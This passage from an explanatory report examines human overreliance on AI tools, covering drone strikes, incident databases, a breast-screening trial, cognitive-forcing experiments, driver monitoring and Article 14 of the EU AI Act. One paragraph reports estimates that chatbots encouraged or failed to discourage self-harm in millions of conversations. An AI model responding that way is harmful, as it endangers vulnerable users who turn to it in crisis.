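Elish draws on a few prominent accidents and their press coverage, which can show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. Experiments give mixed results. In three studies described in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a 2018 paper on shared control of cars, people blamed machine drivers substantially, often as much as they blamed human drivers in similar roles. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less when both it and a human had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, a 2026 survey of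 fire-service staff, cites research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm.

People therefore do not automatically shift blame from the machine to the operator. To decide whether an operator has been blamed unfairly, it is more useful to ask what her job required. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* recommends considering whether the role demanded too much of her or gave her conflicting duties. The Tempe operator's job required her to pay attention for longer than people can easily manage, which reduces her share of the blame but does not remove it.

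### The Kabul drone strike

The US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows that people can make a similar mistake without a system like Maven. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the United States called it a "tragic mistake". Crootof attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit what one already believes or wants. The operators took ambiguous information as evidence that they had found a legitimate target. She gives the same explanation for a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people.

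Neither strike meets the premise of error, because in Crootof's account their own expectations misled the operators, rather than a system's wrong output. In practice the two biases can combine, since a software recommendation can create an expectation that people then find reasons to confirm.

Kabul also complicates the claim that a death would not have happened without overreliance. Suppose a military strikes the wrong target 2% of the time without software and 3% of the time when staff rely on software too much. If the excessive reliance only adds errors, two of every three wrong strikes would have happened anyway, so it explains any particular one with a probability of one in three. In general, if the error rate is *r*₀ without the excessive reliance and *r*₁ with it, that probability is

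(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁.

Under the formula, the share of errors due to the way people use the software exceeds one half only when the error rate has more than doubled. If the software also prevents some human errors, the true share is higher than the calculated one. Applying the formula to Minab would require error rates that the Pentagon has not published.

Error rates also don't account for the number of strikes. A team that hits 100 targets with a 2% error rate makes two mistakes, while a faster team that hits 1,000 with a 1% error rate makes ten. The second team is more accurate but kills more people by mistake. Overreliance explains the extra deaths only if commanders ordered more strikes because they wrongly thought the software had made the necessary checks. If they knew it had not, they accepted the extra deaths.

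### What incident databases can count

There is no complete register of deaths caused by overreliance. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms, most of which do not involve a death. In September 2026, its recent entries included reports of a police officer who had used licence-plate readers to track a woman and a medical note-taking program that had falsely recorded drug use by a patient.

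Ibrahim and colleagues tried to find the cases of overreliance in this database by giving the title and description of each of 1,339 entries to three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the models to exclude malicious uses such as scams, and counted an entry only if all three classed it as overreliance. This left 147 entries, or 11%. The yearly number of cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and overreliance made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

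One researcher then classified 100 of the entries without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The paper's figures imply that the researcher confirmed 26 of the 37 entries the models counted and would have added 11 of the other 63. If those rates held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 counted entries would be correct, and the models would have missed about 208 more. The real total would be around 310, more than twice the published count.

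Even this correction is uncertain, because it rests on one person's judgement and a small sample. According to the paper, half of the sample came from entries the models had counted, but its table shows 37%. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe a trend but not to support stronger claims. A title and a short description also rarely show what someone could have known about a system, so the models had little basis for judging whether the reliance was excessive.

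*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often its use causes harm and how often people report that harm. A rising count therefore does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. If the rate of harm halves while use triples and reporting doubles, the number of recorded incidents will triple.

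Their example concerns Americans who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations with bad responses rose by two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. These rough estimates extend OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, and they count bad responses rather than deaths.

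Press reports capture very little of this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI systems, says that public interest in AI raises the database's counts, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. It suggests that underreporting is probably the larger problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of incidents involving children, says that such records favour sudden events that lead to legal action. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. These databases also miss AI-related deaths when nobody suspects that software played a part.

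The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 18,935 entries in November 2026. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. It tracks events almost as they happen, but its total is no closer to a count of deaths, since recent entries include job cuts at the airline Qantas and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

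The monitor uses language models to sort news stories, which the OECD does not independently verify. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to appear as a separate event. This especially affects deaths, because a crash, the lawsuit and the official report may be years apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for their self-harm example, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

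The monitor also reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is not a death rate, which would require dividing deaths by the number of people exposed to a system or the number of decisions made with it.

### Deaths from relying too little

People can also die because someone ignored a good system or never had one. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people discount a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the system demonstrably outperforms human judgement. A resulting death may look like ordinary human error, and nobody may think to report it as an AI incident.

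The best evidence of what good software can add comes from medicine. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening or to screening in which software determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancer.

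The main question in the final analysis was how many women developed interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The other figures come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

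| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, without a significant rise in false alarms. These results include any mistakes radiologists made by trusting the software too much. The programme relied on the software to decide which scans needed only one reader, and the trial suggests that this reliance was justified.

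The evidence on interval cancers is less certain. The rates correspond to about 82 women screened with AI and 93 screened without it, a 12% reduction, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, and it succeeded, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

None of these measures counts deaths. Interval cancers are a reasonable proxy because, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, they tend to be more aggressive and have higher mortality than cancers found at screening. But they can't show how many lives the software saved. For every million women screened, the trial's rates would mean 1,400 more cancers found at screening but only about 210 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining cancers might have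 been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness. The European panel thinks the extra detections mostly reflect a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial had not yet produced this evidence in 2022, so not using the software then did not by itself make a clinic underreliant. A clinic that rejects it now needs a better reason, such as different equipment or a different patient population. Longer follow-up could show whether deaths also fell, but it would be very hard to say which women would have lived if their clinic had used the software.

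## What reduces overreliance

A good remedy for overreliance stops people from following bad AI advice without making them reject good advice. This is hard to achieve. Interventions made reliance more appropriate in seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, made it less appropriate in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees a suggestion before forming a view tends to start from it. If she has to commit to an answer first, she will notice when the software's suggestion differs and may ask why. Requiring an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision.

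*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether withholding an AI's advice at first reduces overreliance. Its 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

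| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the improvement there alone would have raised the overall score by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. This implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right, apparently because forcing made people reject some good advice as well.

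Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is mainly that people who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The average rating for wanting to use the system often was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing designs and 3.78 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

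The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Other people's improvement, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant. Forcing also takes time, and a 30-second wait for each of 1,000 recommendations would add more than eight hours of work.

Deciding first may lead to worse decisions when the software is better than the person. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered before seeing its opinion averaged 82% and those who saw it first averaged 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. The trial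 included no planted errors, so it is better evidence of how doctors use good advice than of how they resist bad advice.

In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the model often repeated them despite instructions to disregard them. A fixed classifier would not have this problem. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the chat and 3% of the time when they were not. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should therefore write down her answer but not show it to the chatbot until it has given its own.

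### Explanations that make checking easier

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a software recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. One possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent and don't check the explanation for bad reasoning.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but not in easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves with little effort. Simpler explanations and larger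 payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance. This fits the earlier checking rule, since a good explanation makes checking easier.

Mazes are a favourable test because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes this easy. An explanation of Lobna Hemid's VioGén grade, for example, could have listed the answers it was based on, but not what she was too tired to tell the police.

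Language models can produce detailed explanations for almost any answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats, a plain answer and a list of five possible diagnoses, brought smaller gains that could be due to chance.

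Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of diagnoses. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, 63% to 80% of the time when the wrong diagnosis headed a list, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a plain answer. The reasoning doesn't seem to have reduced overreliance compared with a plain answer, although these figures are imprecise because each format had only four to seven cases with wrong advice. The reasoning group did perform better than the plain-answer group, probably in part because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, perhaps because radiologists were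 more willing to follow correct advice that came with reasons.

The list may have done badly because five named possibilities look complete, which discourages a doctor from thinking of a sixth. Explanations can also harm people who know too little to check them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found in a trial of 111 medical students that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

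### Showing uncertainty

People can use a display of uncertainty to decide which answers to check. Suppose software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and it marks 200 cases as doubtful, including 40 of the 50 errors. A reviewer can then see 80% of the errors by examining only the doubtful cases, a fifth of the total. But she may stop looking at the other 800 cases, which contain the remaining ten errors.

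One design that Buçinca and colleagues tested showed participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low. This design did not perform significantly better than an explanation without the confidence figure.

A trial with a language model had a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. These ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Doctors with this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

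The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to catch than errors ChatGPT makes by itself. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor will see a green light beside a wrong answer and have even less reason to check it.

### Warnings and training

Critics of many safety measures often object that telling people to be careful does little. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a typical warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument, presented as ChatGPT's, for the other diagnosis. They switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time when the argument came with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one.

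This is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems. The students gave the advice only about half the weight people typically give an adviser in similar experiments, so the warning had little overreliance to reduce. The margin of error was also so wide that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a switch.

Other evidence supports the objection better. The drivers in the two fatal Ford crashes knew the system's limits and had received alerts, and the doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite a 20-hour course on AI. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education beforehand. A general warning also doesn't help people tell which answer is wrong. Someone who takes it seriously can check everything, which takes a lot of time, or discount everything, including good advice.

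People may rely less on an automated aid after experiencing its failures than after being warned that it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system with help from an automated aid. Participants who had encountered the aid's failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

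Training of this kind is most useful when failures follow a pattern. For example, Patriot crews could have practised on the misclassifications the Army had already seen in tests. A new version of the software may fail in different ways, so an organisation has to update the exercises whenever it updates the software. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with chatbot practice, and notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

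### Second reviewers and records of overrides

A second reviewer can catch what the first missed, but only if her judgement is independent. In the flight simulations, pairs did no better than individuals. The second reviewer should therefore have different evidence where possible, and decide before seeing the software's output or her colleague's decision.

Having two people review each case can double the cost. The Swedish breast-screening trial suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which software decides which scans need two readers. However, the trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the second reader contributed. An organisation also needs good evidence that the software can identify the easy cases before removing a reader from them.

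Managers can record how often reviewers override the software to check whether they are doing more than approving its recommendations, but the rate alone doesn't show how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each office overrides 50. One rejects 40 wrong recommendations and ten right ones, while the other rejects two wrong ones and 48 right ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first office has caught 80% of the errors and the second only 4%.

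A manager needs cases with known answers to tell the offices apart. She can check a random sample of past decisions or add deliberate errors to the reviewers' work, as airport security systems do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Fifty planted errors would give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer caught half of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 36% and 64%. Planted errors can also be dangerous in live work, because someone might act on them before they are removed.

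Recording the reviewer's first answer also helps. Everett and colleagues did this, so they could see that the AI's second opinion had improved doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. These records can reveal overreliance but don't necessarily reduce it. They might if managers use them to hold people accountable for accuracy, which reduced automation bias in earlier experiments. Rewarding agreement with the software, as UnitedHealth's subsidiary allegedly did, would probably increase overreliance.

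### Reminders for drivers

Driver monitoring is meant to restore attention as it fades. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo tested 76 people on a track in cars that steered and controlled their speed under the driver's supervision. After up to 30 minutes, the drivers encountered a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

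Many of these drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A camera that detects when a driver is looking at her phone can't detect that she sees a stopped car and is waiting for the automation to brake. Automatic emergency braking is therefore an important complement to better monitoring, and the NTSB asked Ford to change both.

Drivers can also learn to satisfy attention reminders without learning to supervise the system. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings. As they gained experience, the warnings escalated beyond the first reminder 64% less often, but the drivers also turned their attention elsewhere sooner after a reminder stopped.

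Reminders can therefore change behaviour, but neither study shows that they prevent crashes on public roads. The Volvo study had no comparable group driving without automation, and the insurers' study was far too small. Its 14 drivers covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, whereas Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. To measure an effect on deaths, researchers would need records from very large fleets of otherwise similar cars, some of which had stricter monitoring.

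### Checks for missing context

More attention doesn't help when the decisive fact is not on the screen. The failures in Minab, Spain and Mie suggest three practical checks:

- Show the age and source of each important record. The date should be when somebody last confirmed the fact, because a database can copy a ten-year-old label into a new file and stamp it with today's date.
- State what the system does not see. A risk score could carry a note that it includes no information from neighbours or schools and nothing since the last interview.
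- Before an irreversible act, require one check against a source that did not supply the system's data. For a military target this could be a recent photograph or a search of local business listings, and for a child at risk it could be a visit.

These checks have much less experimental support than cognitive forcing. The closest test of having a system state what it doesn't know is the small study by Hua and colleagues, in which chatbots asked about missing medical facts before giving advice when researchers told them to. No public figures show how well Palantir's change to Maven works. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania who were less likely to follow wrong scores had information of their own, which is encouraging but wasn't a trial of a required check.

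The first two checks add little work once they are in the software, although staff may stop reading a note that appears on every case. The outside check takes much more time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are out of date and a ten-minute search would expose 16 of them. Searching for all 1,000 would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people, and could prevent 16 strikes on the wrong place. A commander who can't spare that many people could instead approve fewer targets a day.

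A reviewer's check should produce a record of what she looked at and what she found. If she only has to tick a box, she can do so without leaving the screen she is already using. Organisations could test the requirement by planting outdated entries in a training exercise and comparing teams with and without the check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, or sell them under their own name, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must enable those people to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

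For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article covers some of the conditions of a real review, but it does not set a minimum time for each case or explicitly protect reviewers from a penalty for refusing.

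These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain tools for policing, employment and access to public benefits. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

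Article 14 would not have covered many of the fatal cases even if they had happened in Europe after those dates. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle rules. A general chatbot does not automatically become high-risk when someone asks it about chest pain. The Act's high-risk list includes police tools that, like VioGén, assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but it is less clear whether VioGén's weighted questionnaire meets the Act's definition of AI.

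The objection to warnings applies to Article 14's duty to keep people aware of automation bias. A provider might try to meet that duty with a paragraph in the manual and a notice on the screen, which would probably change little. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective and mentions suitable interface tools, so regulators could require a provider to show what share of planted errors reviewers catch with its interface, and how much correct advice they reject. This would partly meet Green's demand that agencies prove their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.
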